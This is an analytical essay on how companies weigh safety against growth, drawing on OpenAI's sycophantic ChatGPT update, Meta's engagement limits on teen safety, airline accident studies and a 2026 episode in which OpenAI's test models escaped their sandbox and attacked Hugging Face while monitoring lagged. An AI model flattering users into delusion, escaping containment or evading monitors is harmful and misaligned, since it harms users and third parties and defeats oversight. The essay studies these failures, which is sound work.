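OpenAI had to decide whether to release HH, which had done well in tests but made the company's own experts uneasy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the release process did not yet include their work. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so such a test was possible. OpenAI released HH anyway, and later said it had done so because trial users reacted positively.

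The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved both intelligence and personality. Users immediately complained about the flattery. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

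The restored version, called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too. Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were annoyingly sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Even while correcting its mistake, the company prioritized improvements it could measure.

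It is hard to say how much harm HH did. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH probably accounts for few of these cases, because it was available for only a few days, while GG and other versions were in use for much longer.

### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI published its detailed account on May 2, 2025, days after the rollback, and the Times published its investigation that November. In both accounts, the numbers looked good, some experts had doubts, and OpenAI went ahead. The accounts differ on what those experts warned about.

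OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The Times describes a discussion channel created for sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the channel was separate from the formal test results. In that case, people in the company had identified the problem, but their warning had not reached the release process as a formal test result. If the people who decided on the release had read the channel, OpenAI's account makes the warning sound vaguer than it was.

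Neither account names the person who decided, but OpenAI's describes the decision as a choice between good results and "the subjective flags of the expert testers". The company therefore knew that its testers were uneasy, but it did not know how often the model flattered people. Local rationality explains part of what happened, because a sycophancy test might well have changed the decision, but it does not explain why OpenAI released the update before running one.

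The accounts also give different impressions of HH's appeal. OpenAI wrote that trial users seemed to like the model, and listed usage patterns among the things A/B tests measure. The Times reported that users were more likely to return each day, which is commercially valuable as well as a sign of approval. Lambert rejected the suspicion that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose. After talking to people who train model behavior at several developers, he wrote that increasing user retention "isn't remotely on their radar", and he called the episode a training and evaluation error.

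Lambert and the Times may both be right, because they describe different groups. Training staff can ignore return rates while product staff treat them as an important measure. If training staff then add a reward signal that favors flattery, and product staff pick the version that brings people back, the company gets a flattering chatbot that neither group intended.

The Times and OpenAI also differ, though less sharply, on the cause. According to the Times, OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on how several changes combined, though it describes this as an early assessment.

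### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models before launch, and let testers' impressions block a launch. It did not specify how many testers would have to object or who would judge whether their concerns were serious enough.

The chatbot's behavior appears to have improved. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

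OpenAI also began counting things it had not counted before. After GPT-5's release, a team under Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people, and signs of unusually strong emotional attachment in 0.15%.

This progress came from better measurement and training, so it does not show whether OpenAI would stop a launch because experts disliked a model with good metrics. The 2026 delay of GPT-6 Astra does not show this either, because OpenAI delayed the model over its possible hacking ability, a risk the company's written framework already covered. The alignment evaluation that OpenAI introduced by September 2026 can block a model, but it is a formal test and does not rely on experts' impressions. Nick Turley's "Code Orange" message of October 2025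 showed that the pressure for growth continued.

The public evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore does not show whether OpenAI kept the part of its promise about impressions. The company could have blocked a launch without outsiders learning of it, so the lack of a known example does not prove that it broke the promise. To find out, outsiders would need to see which objections testers raised before each release and how the company responded.

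### When overruling the experts is reasonable

Testers are often wrong, and someone who spends hours looking for a problem may start to imagine one. A company that stopped every time a tester felt uneasy would release very little. Lambert was sympathetic to OpenAI for this reason. He estimated that a developer checks hundreds of signals before a release, and noted that new models often behave oddly in ways that are hard to pin down.

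An invented example shows how overruling testers could be the right policy. Suppose 5 of every 100 candidate updates that pass all the formal tests would cause serious trouble. Testers are uneasy about 4 of those 5, but also about 19 of the 95 harmless ones. If the company blocked all 23, it would lose 19 good updates to avoid 4 bad ones. That would be worthwhile only if releasing a bad update did at least 4.75 times as much harm as blocking a good one.

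A bad release might well do less harm than that if it only slightly changes how a model formats its answers. A chatbot that encourages delusions does much more harm, especially when hundreds of millions of people use it. OpenAI admitted that it had not fully recognized how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, so it may have underestimated the harm a bad release could do.

The many good scores were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Mathematics and coding tests do not measure whether a model flatters people. The A/B test was even less reassuring, because users who enjoy flattery are likely to favor a flattering model. No other check covered what the testers had noticed, so the other results did not contradict them.

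OpenAI could also have delayed HH briefly while staff wrote a simple sycophancy test, for example by giving the model bad business ideas and counting how often it praised them. A short delay would have been far less drastic than abandoning the update, so even a fairly unreliable warning could have justified it.

Developers could learn how much to trust their testers by recording every objection before a launch and comparing it with what happened afterward. Outsiders cannot make that comparison from the GPT-4o case alone. They know about Model Behavior's warning because it turned out to be right, but not how often OpenAI's testers have had similar concerns about models that caused no trouble.

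## When safety is measured but must not reduce growth: social media companies

A company that measures a harm can learn how serious it is, but must still decide how much growth to give up to reduce it. Staff at Facebook, which also owns Instagram and renamed itself Meta in 2021, counted unwanted messages, surveyed teenagers about how the apps made them feel, and estimated how many users the company would lose with each remedy. The company's internal documents mostly show leaders setting a limit on one goal rather than weighing these figures against one another.

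### Which goal is the limit?

An acceptable-level rule requires a goal only to reach a set level, and a company can apply it to either safety or growth. It can pursue growth as long as safety stays above a minimum, or work on safety as long as that work does not reduce growth too much.

Suppose a social media company is considering two projects. Under its growth rule, a project must increase use of the app and may increase views of harmful posts by at most 1%. Under its safety rule, a project must reduce views of harmful posts and may reduce use by at most 0.5%.

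| Project | Change in use | Change in views of harmful posts | Growth rule | Safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show more suggested posts | +1% | +0.5% | Accept | Reject |
| Promote reshared posts less | −0.3% | −8% | Reject | Accept |

Each rule includes both goals, but the two rules lead to opposite decisions on both projects. A company can also use both, judging product staff's projects by the growth rule and safety staff's proposals by the safety rule. With these limits, both projects would go ahead. But if leaders cut the acceptable loss of use from 0.5% to zero, the safety proposal fails and the product project still passes. The company could truthfully say that it considers safety and growth in every decision, although only product staff may make the other group's figures worse.

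### Facebook's points for interaction

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, changed the goal of the product managers responsible for the News Feed, Facebook's main feed of posts, from helping people find relevant content to getting friends and family to interact more. Zuckerberg presented this as a sacrifice for users' well-being and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

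The new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), gave points for each response to a post. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30, even if it was angry. A photo with 100 likes would therefore earn 100 points, while a post with 10 likes and 10 significant comments would earn 310. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how well the people knew each other.

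The change worked by Facebook's business measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that people spent less time on the service, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. In surveys that summer, however, many users said their feeds had become worse.

Facebook's integrity staff, who worked on the quality and trustworthiness of content, found that misinformation and violent material were unusually common among reshared posts. Publishers and political parties had also adapted to the algorithm's new points. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the algorithm. Publishers and parties wanted more traffic and so had reason to blame Facebook, but the staff's own analysis was consistent with their complaints. A Facebook spokesman replied that a ranking change had not caused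 the world's divisions, and that some had been growing for decades. That was a fair answer to a very broad charge, but it didn't address the integrity staff's narrower claim about which posts the algorithm spread.

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who neither follow nor know the original author. Staff later focused on a part of the algorithm that promoted a post if people further down a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it again. In early tests, reducing that boost for posts about health and civic matters, such as politics, helped slow the spread of false content. Facebook made this change in spring 2020.

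Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. In an April 2020 memo, she told colleagues that he was open to testing it but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The memo gives no figure for "material", but the acceptable loss seems to have been small.

This limit was especially hard to meet because it used the measure that had caused the problem. A change that reduced the spread of provocative posts would presumably also reduce comments and reshares, so the more effective a change was, the more likely it was to breach the limit.

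Local rationality helps explain how the problem began, since product managers were pursuing the goal their chief executive had set. It explains much less about why the problem lasted, because Zuckerberg had heard the integrity team's proposals and chose the limit himself. One former employee described his power over the company as dictatorial (Fortune, 2021).

Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, defended the arrangement to Hagey and Horwitz, saying that people will exploit any optimization and that the integrity team existed to find and reduce the damage. But the team could do only part of that job if it was not allowed to lower the product group's metric. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to the likelihood of comments and shares on political content. Backstrom said the disadvantages of relying on engagement for such sensitive subjects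 now outweighed the benefits.

### Limits with numbers at Instagram

More detailed evidence comes from a lawsuit by American school districts against Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google. *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) quotes hundreds of internal messages and documents, which the districts' lawyers chose to help them win. Meta had already objected to this kind of selection when state governments sued it in 2023, complaining of "selective quotes and cherry-picked documents," according to JURIST's *NYT and WSJ* (2023).

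According to the districts' brief, a technical document allowed changes to Meta's ranking algorithm to worsen safety by up to 0.1% for users in general and up to 0.24% for teenagers. Meta's expert witness agreed that this could plausibly be less protective of teenagers than it should be. Meta may have set a looser limit for teenagers because results for a smaller group vary more by chance, but the brief does not give the company's reason.

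Even a strict limit on how much each change can worsen safety can allow a large total decline. If a company made 100 changes and each worsened the safety measure by the full 0.1%, the measure would end up about 10.5% worse. At 0.24% per change, it would be about 27% worse. Real changes would not all reach the limit, and some would improve safety, but only a limit on the total would rule out such a decline.

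Safety proposals could reduce growth only by a limited amount. In 2021 Instagram developed Take a Break, which reminds people to stop after a long session. The team planned to "disregard" any version that caused material losses in what it called ecosystem metrics, which the lawyers interpret as growth, engagement and revenue. Staff could not test a version that was on by default for new teenage users, because leaders thought it would look bad to switch the feature off again. Instagram released it as an optional setting, and 0.45% of users adopted it. Meta instead publicly emphasized that more than 90% of the teenagers who set the reminders kept them.

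A break reminder works by getting people to use the app less, so an effective one is likely to reduce use by more than a tight limit allows, while one that hardly anyone turns on will easily stay within it. The rule therefore favored the weakest version, even if nobody on the team wanted a weak feature.

Project Daisy was Meta's plan to hide the number of likes on posts. The company's researchers found that hiding likes reduced how often people compared themselves with others, but also reduced advertising revenue by 1% and time spent by 0.29%. If the 1% applied to all of Facebook's 2020 revenue of $86 billion, the loss would have been about $860 million a year. Zuckerberg saw some merit in hiding likes but was unconvinced that a full launch would be positive. Instagram made hiding likes optional in 2021, and fewer than 1% of users turned it on. One employee complained that leaders had set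 the standard for well-being improvements "too high to be achievable".

### Private accounts for teenagers

Instagram eventually made teenagers' accounts private by default, although its growth team had expected the change to lose many teenage users. In 2019 a company researcher interviewed users, who described unwanted sexual messages and mostly thought that younger people's accounts should start out private. The researcher recommended this default for all teenagers. Leaders asked the growth team how it would affect engagement, and by spring 2020 the team had estimated a loss of 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year.

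Other staff estimated that the change would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in direct messages. That April, leaders decided against new default settings, then asked the well-being researchers for an explanation that would "frame" the decision.

The groups gave their recommendations again in August 2020. The policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all favored launching the change immediately. Only the growth team opposed it, predicting that Instagram would have 2.2% fewer daily teenage users within five years. Meta did not launch the change that year, and the districts' brief quotes an internal explanation that "the growth impact was too high".

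Both sides had figures, so Kerr's point about the appeal of simple figures does not fully explain this outcome. One side counted lost users and the other counted unwanted messages, and nobody appears to have agreed how many prevented messages were worth one lost user. The decision also did not depend on how many teams supported each side. The growth team's estimate worked almost as a veto, although the team may have had no formal power to block the launch.

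In 2021 Instagram began preselecting the private option when new users under 16 chose between a public and a private account. At the end of 2024, as part of a package called Teen Accounts, Meta made accounts private by default for all teenagers, including existing users.

The brief contains no later estimate showing that the change would reduce growth less than before. It attributes the change to five years of public pressure, scrutiny and lawsuits, which seems likely but is hard to prove from messages that mostly date from before 2024. Meta says it launched Teen Accounts to give teenagers automatic protection and parents more control, but one employee described the 2021 version as an attempt to look good to regulators so that they would not block a planned Instagram for children under 13.

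It is also unclear how well the new protections work. In a September 2025 report, former Meta employee Arturo Béjar and four advocacy groups examined 47 of Instagram's 53 safety features for teenagers and found that 60% were unavailable or did not work as advertised (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Meta rejected that assessment.

### What the courts added in 2026

Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta in March 2026. In May, Meta settled the first school-district case due for trial, which a Kentucky district had brought. Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026) reports that YouTube, Snap and TikTok had already settled. Meta said it remained focused on building protections such as Teen Accounts.

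A separate federal case brought by 29 states raised the question of who in a company knows about a harm. The states accused Meta of misleading the public about whether its apps were addictive. Meta replied that social media addiction was not an established condition, and that even if some employees thought the apps were addictive, this did not prove that the executives who denied it knew they were.

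The judge let the case go to trial. Her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, cites emails about problematic use that staff sent Zuckerberg in 2019. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, received a copy of at least one. In sworn testimony, Zuckerberg agreed that Meta knew problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users. The judge also thought that internal documents supported the states' theory that Meta's tools for limiting time were a public relations exercise, which would be a case of decoupling. But at that stage she had to interpret the evidence in the states' favor, and she decided only that a jury could reasonably agree with them.

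The trial began on August 18 and ended without a jury verdict. PBS reported that Mosseri had started to defend Meta's record on child safety when the two sides settled. The California Attorney General's Office announced the agreement on August 26 in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The judge approved it the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta will pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years. Meta (2026) put the total at about $18 billion and said that roughly 30% of it depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and making matching payments.

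Several of the terms reverse or extend decisions that growth estimates had influenced.

| Feature | Meta's earlier decision | Settlement terms for users under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Like counts | Optional setting to hide them, 2021 | Hidden |
| Time limits | Optional break reminders, 2021 | Two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit |
| Cosmetic surgery filters | Temporary ban lifted, 2020 | Banned, though Meta says it already blocked them for teenagers |
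| Private accounts | Partial in 2021, all teenagers in 2024 | Meta must keep the default |

For these features, Meta can no longer make teenagers' safety conditional on growth, and an independent auditor will check that it complies. But the limit on lost use is still part of the bargaining. If YouTube and TikTok accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour. Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another.

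Meta admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*), so the settlement does not establish that the lawyers interpreted every document correctly. Some observers also thought the states had won concessions that a court could not constitutionally have imposed.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Meta also develops AI and offers chatbots inside its apps. In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which defined acceptable behavior for the chatbots. The document allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child, although it prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

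Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It said the passages about children were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and it removed them after Reuters asked about them.

The rules were a kind of acceptable-level rule for text, since they stated that a permitted answer was not necessarily ideal. Their approval also shows that having more groups review a decision does not guarantee that it is made carefully. Each group may have checked only its own concerns, with the lawyers looking for legal risk and the engineers for rules they could apply. That would be local rationality, but Reuters did not report what each group reviewed. The groups may also have all read the passages and accepted them.

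Messages made public in January 2026 through New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta show that the company's child safety staff warned against romantic chatbot companions in early 2024, according to Reuters. Employees also pushed for controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off, and one wrote that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking documents and said the documents showed that Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. Also in January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on parental controls.

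These reports do not estimate how many users the parental controls would have driven away. They show safety staff losing an argument, and possibly a chief executive deciding it, but they are weaker evidence than the Instagram documents of a limit on how much growth could be lost.

### How far the comparison with AI developers goes

An AI developer could easily repeat the MSI problem. OpenAI tracks how often people return to ChatGPT, and some return partly because it flatters them. If the company required every fix for flattery to leave return rates unchanged, it would tend to reject the fixes that worked best. It could also make the safer behavior an optional setting, which few people would find. Small allowances can add up over successive models, so a developer would need to compare each new model with a fixed earlier one as well as with its immediate predecessor.

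AI developers face different financial pressures from social media companies. Meta earned nearly all of its 2024 revenue from advertising, so more time in its apps generally meant more money. AI developers rely more on subscriptions and usage fees from businesses. A subscriber who chats for an extra hour pays nothing more but adds to the developer's computing costs. Developers still want that subscriber to renew, however, and OpenAI's move into advertising, over which one of its researchers resigned, brings its incentives closer to Meta's.

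Percentage limits also suit some harms much better than others. Users receive millions of unwanted messages a day, so a company can detect a small increase and decide whether to accept it. An AI model might never help anyone with a biological weapon during an A/B test, but one case could be catastrophic. A limit that allowed this risk to grow by 0.1% per update would make little sense, because nobody can measure it that precisely.

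Social media companies can measure some harms by asking users about them. In a 2021 survey, 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. Surveys may miss some chatbot harms, because someone whose delusions a chatbot has encouraged may not think anything is wrong and may rate the conversation highly. But AI developers can look for harms before release by giving a model thousands of invented conversations and examining its answers. This is harder for Instagram, where harms depend heavily on how millions of real people treat one another.

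AI developers may also find it harder to deny responsibility. Section 230, a US law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and it limited which features of Instagram and Facebook the states could base their claims on. It is much less clear that the law protects a company whose own model generated the harmful text.

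## Attending to goals in turn: deadlines, competition and incidents

Facebook's limit on lost interactions at least made the company consider safety and growth in the same decision. Under sequential attention, a company deals with its conflicting goals one at a time and may never compare them.

According to Cyert and March, a company switches between goals based on its aspiration level for each one, which is the result it regards as good enough. Managers pay little attention to a goal while results stay above that level and start looking for remedies when results fall below it.

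### How a shortfall redirects attention

Suppose a developer wants its user base to grow by at least 5% a quarter and will accept up to two serious safety incidents. Its leaders always work on the goal that most recently fell short.

| Quarter | Growth in users | Serious incidents | What leaders work on next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1 | Growth |
| 2 | 6% | 2 | Growth |
| 3 | 8% | 4 | Safety |
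| 4 | 4% | 1 | Growth |

Weak growth in the first quarter makes the leaders push for more users. Growth and the number of incidents are both acceptable in the second quarter, so the leaders keep pushing, even though incidents have doubled. They turn to safety only after four incidents in the third quarter. Their remedies work but make the product less attractive, growth falls to 4%, and the leaders go back to pursuing users. If the remedy for each problem causes the other, the company can alternate between them indefinitely.

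Aspiration levels also change. Cyert and March thought that a company sets its new level by combining the old level, its own recent results and the results of comparable companies. Suppose these count for 50%, 30% and 20%. If the developer's old growth target was 5%, its own growth was 8% and a rival grew by 20% in the third quarter, the new target would be 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 20 = 8.9%. Growth of 8%, which easily beat the old target, would now fall short, largely because of the rival's growth.

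The same calculation gives a less strict safety standard. The developer would now accept 3.4 incidents (0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 6), so its four incidents would seem only slightly too many. A fast-growing, careless rival can therefore draw a company's attention away from safety without anyone deciding that safety matters less.

Safety probably has another disadvantage at an AI developer, because the worst kinds of accident may not happen for years, and until one does, the safety goal appears to have been met.

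The theory does not say what a company does when it falls short on both goals at once. Research on airlines offers an answer.

### What airlines do when profits are low

Many people expect competition to make companies less careful. A company that is losing money or customers concentrates on its finances, and safety measures are expensive. Airlines are a good test because investigators keep detailed records of their accidents.

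Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve studied how airlines worldwide responded to a hull loss, an accident that leaves an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. An airline can replace models that seem less safe with more reliable ones, but it may have to sell the old aircraft at a discount and buy the new ones at a premium. Gaba and Greve combined accident records with data on airlines' fleets to see whether an airline's profits affected its response.

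INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* summarizes the results. Among airlines with above-average safety records, low-profit carriers increased their aircraft sales by 55% after a hull loss, compared with 29% for high-profit carriers. Among airlines with below-average records, low-profit carriers were 50% more likely to sell aircraft than high-profit ones. Less profitable airlines were also more inclined to sell when media coverage of their aircraft was at its worst.

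The first difference is smaller than it looks. If both kinds of airline would normally sell 100 aircraft, the less profitable ones would sell 155 after an accident, about 20% more than the 129 the more profitable ones would sell.

Gaba and Greve's explanation is that managers who fall short on several goals begin to worry about the company's survival, and then prioritize the goal that seems most important for survival. For an airline, that goal is safety, because a weak carrier might not survive the scandal of another crash, though a profitable one probably could.

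Gaba and Greve acknowledge, however, good evidence that airlines' safety records get worse when profits are low. Greve suggested a reason in INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones*. Top managers decide whether to sell aircraft, and they know what an accident would do to the company. Lower-level managers may cut costs without fully seeing the effect on safety, and top managers may replace aircraft partly to compensate for those cuts. An airline can therefore have both worried leaders and a worsening safety record, as local rationality would predict.

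The study also measures how airlines responded, not whether the response made flying safer. An airline might sell a model mainly to reassure passengers.

### The risk of being close to a target

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied accidents at 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. There were 915, ranging from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane. BYU reports that the risk of an accident was highest when an airline was very close to its profit target, and fell by 7% for every 10% that profits were above or below the target. Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 less serious incidents.

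Madsen thinks that people take risks to reach a goal, often without realizing it. A small saving on maintenance could be enough for an airline that has almost reached its target, but not for one that is far behind. As Dawn (2015) put it, managers near their target may subconsciously pay less attention to safety. This interpretation is plausible, but accident and profit figures cannot show what managers were thinking. The absolute risks were also tiny. Madsen cited an estimate that someone who took a US domestic flight every day would go 36,000 years on average before dying in a crash.

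The studies are compatible because Madsen examined how often accidents happened, while Gaba and Greve examined what companies did afterward. Applied to an AI developer, their findings lead to predictions that differ from the common one.

| Developer's growth or revenue | Common prediction | Gaba and Greve | Madsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far below target | Least attention to safety | Strong response to an incident | Lower risk of an incident |
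| Close to target | Moderate attention | Not compared separately | Highest risk |
| Far above target | Most attention | Weaker response | Lower risk |

If release dates affect staff in the same way as profit targets, Madsen's result implies that the weeks before a release are especially risky. He expects the same pattern in other dangerous industries, such as mining and nuclear power, but did not test it there.

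Gaba and Greve's prediction depends on whether an incident threatens the developer's survival. Airline passengers worry about their own lives and can usually choose another carrier. When an AI model harms someone, the victim may not be a customer. A developer's leaders might then see falling behind a rival as the greater threat to survival and, by Gaba and Greve's reasoning, would put growth first.

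### From "Code Orange" to "code red"

OpenAI's handling of ChatGPT's personality in 2025 resembled the invented example of the four quarters. OpenAI released the flattering update in April and the safer GPT-5 in August. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October Altman was ready to accommodate them, saying OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, customers could now choose a personality such as "quirky" or "friendly", and OpenAI planned to let adults have erotic conversations with the chatbot.

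Turley declared his "Code Orange" the same month. He told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. In his view, then, fixing the safety problem had contributed to the problem with engagement. The declaration came with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, which gave staff little time.

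OpenAI kept working on safety. An October update was meant to help the model recognize users in distress, and the company planned to introduce age verification in December. Its attention had shifted toward growth, but less completely than in the example.

On December 1, 2025, after Google's new Gemini model had beaten OpenAI's on important benchmarks, Altman declared a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay work on advertising and AI agents. According to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*, Altman wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable and more personal, and the company held daily calls and temporarily moved staff between teams.

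During the code red, one goal displaced others, but the projects known to have suffered were commercial. They included several that OpenAI was counting on to help it break even by 2030 (Fortune, 2025). The memo is therefore weak evidence that competition reduced attention to safety, although some of the reassigned staff may have been doing safety work.

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was more worried about Anthropic. The Chinese news article *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss rose from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion, and some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed by the comparison. Altman admitted to TIME that OpenAI was behind where it had wanted to be in both products and research, according to 爱范儿's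 *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026).

### Warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and attacked organizations including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to. OpenAI said the attack did not affect its customers' data.

Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company took no extra security measures. Their account appears in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of an article by New York Times reporters who saw the emails.

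Sequential attention helps explain the executives' answer. A delay would certainly have missed the release date, whereas the danger the employees described had not yet caused an incident. As in the second quarter of the invented example, there was no safety shortfall to redirect the leaders' attention. But the executives may also have considered the warning and sincerely judged the risk small. It is also unclear whether the emails concerned the models that later attacked Hugging Face.

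OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting concerns, but acknowledged that it needed to improve faster (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*). His reply describes OpenAI's general procedures, while the employees were complaining about how the company had handled a particular concern they raised.

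More specific warning signs followed. In late May, an internal team saw models doing things that the tests did not allow. Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue. In early July, OpenAI's security team dealt with a related outage, and the tests then resumed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the outage did not know the significance of what the other team had seen in May.

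The attack was at its worst between July 11 and 13, but OpenAI did not discover that its models were responsible until July 20. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI had contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its models' role on July 21. (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*)

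These warnings failed for different reasons. The May observation illustrates local rationality, because one team had information that another needed, and better communication might have prevented the attack. Better communication would not have helped with the emails, which had already reached top executives. In June, the on-call staff who had the alert also had to decide about the test, and they underestimated how serious the alert was.

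OpenAI also already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents, but not the models in these tests, where monitoring might have helped. 爱范儿's summary of TIME's reporting attributes the omission to OpenAI underestimating what its models could do, which would make it an error of judgment rather than a result of the schedule. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. But the company has improved that monitoring using what it learned from the attack, so the version available in July might have done worse.

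Greve's explanation of the airline results does not fit the period before the attack well. He expected top managers to protect safety while people below them cut corners, but at OpenAI two employees raised the concern and executives put the schedule first. Employees told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many everyday security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. Brockman was also in charge of overhauling OpenAI's products, according to 凤凰网's *领先优势丧失、上市蒙阴影，OpenAI如何被Anthropic反超？* (2026). Giving one executive responsibility for both goals might help balance them, but it also lets that person put off one goal without another group agreeing. It is unclear from reports of the emails which executives answered them.

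OpenAI has admitted that it missed the later signs. In its public summary, it wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report published the same day, it wrote "could have". OpenAI commissioned an independent analysis from two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research. They could not settle the matter because OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, which excludes the May observation, the June alert and the employees' emails.

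### How long attention lasts after an incident

OpenAI's priorities changed quickly after the attack. In August it paused some training for two weeks and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. It kept its largest planned training run on hold and said the cost and delays to its research were significant.

This response does not fit the common prediction, because OpenAI was losing ground to Anthropic at the time. It is closer to that of the less profitable airlines in Gaba and Greve's study, which reacted more strongly to an accident. Fear for the company's survival is one possible reason. Legal pressure is another, since Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and other states asked it to preserve documents. Some online commentators suspected that OpenAI was using the pause to explain disappointing training results, but outsiders had little means of checking this.

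Customers do not seem to have abandoned OpenAI. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on September 11 that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because people were using so much of its computing power. This was less than two months after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack. If its leaders conclude that an incident does little damage to sales, they will have less commercial reason to respond strongly to the next one.

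OpenAI's new rules should last longer than its transfers of staff to safety work. Those staff can move back as soon as another project becomes urgent, but a rule stays in force until someone changes it or people stop following it. Under one new rule, staff who cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most severe kind is false are expected to pause the activity that caused it. In June, staff could let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under this rule they would need a reason to keep it running. OpenAI also set out which teams must respond to an alert and who can approve restarting a test.

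The company's later decisions were mixed. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The following week, Altman told staff that he was open to slowing development if rivals did the same. Such an agreement would reduce the pressure from competitors' results, although companies would have to trust one another to keep it. By the end of September, OpenAI had announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). The company was thus still willing to give up a release more than two months after the attack.

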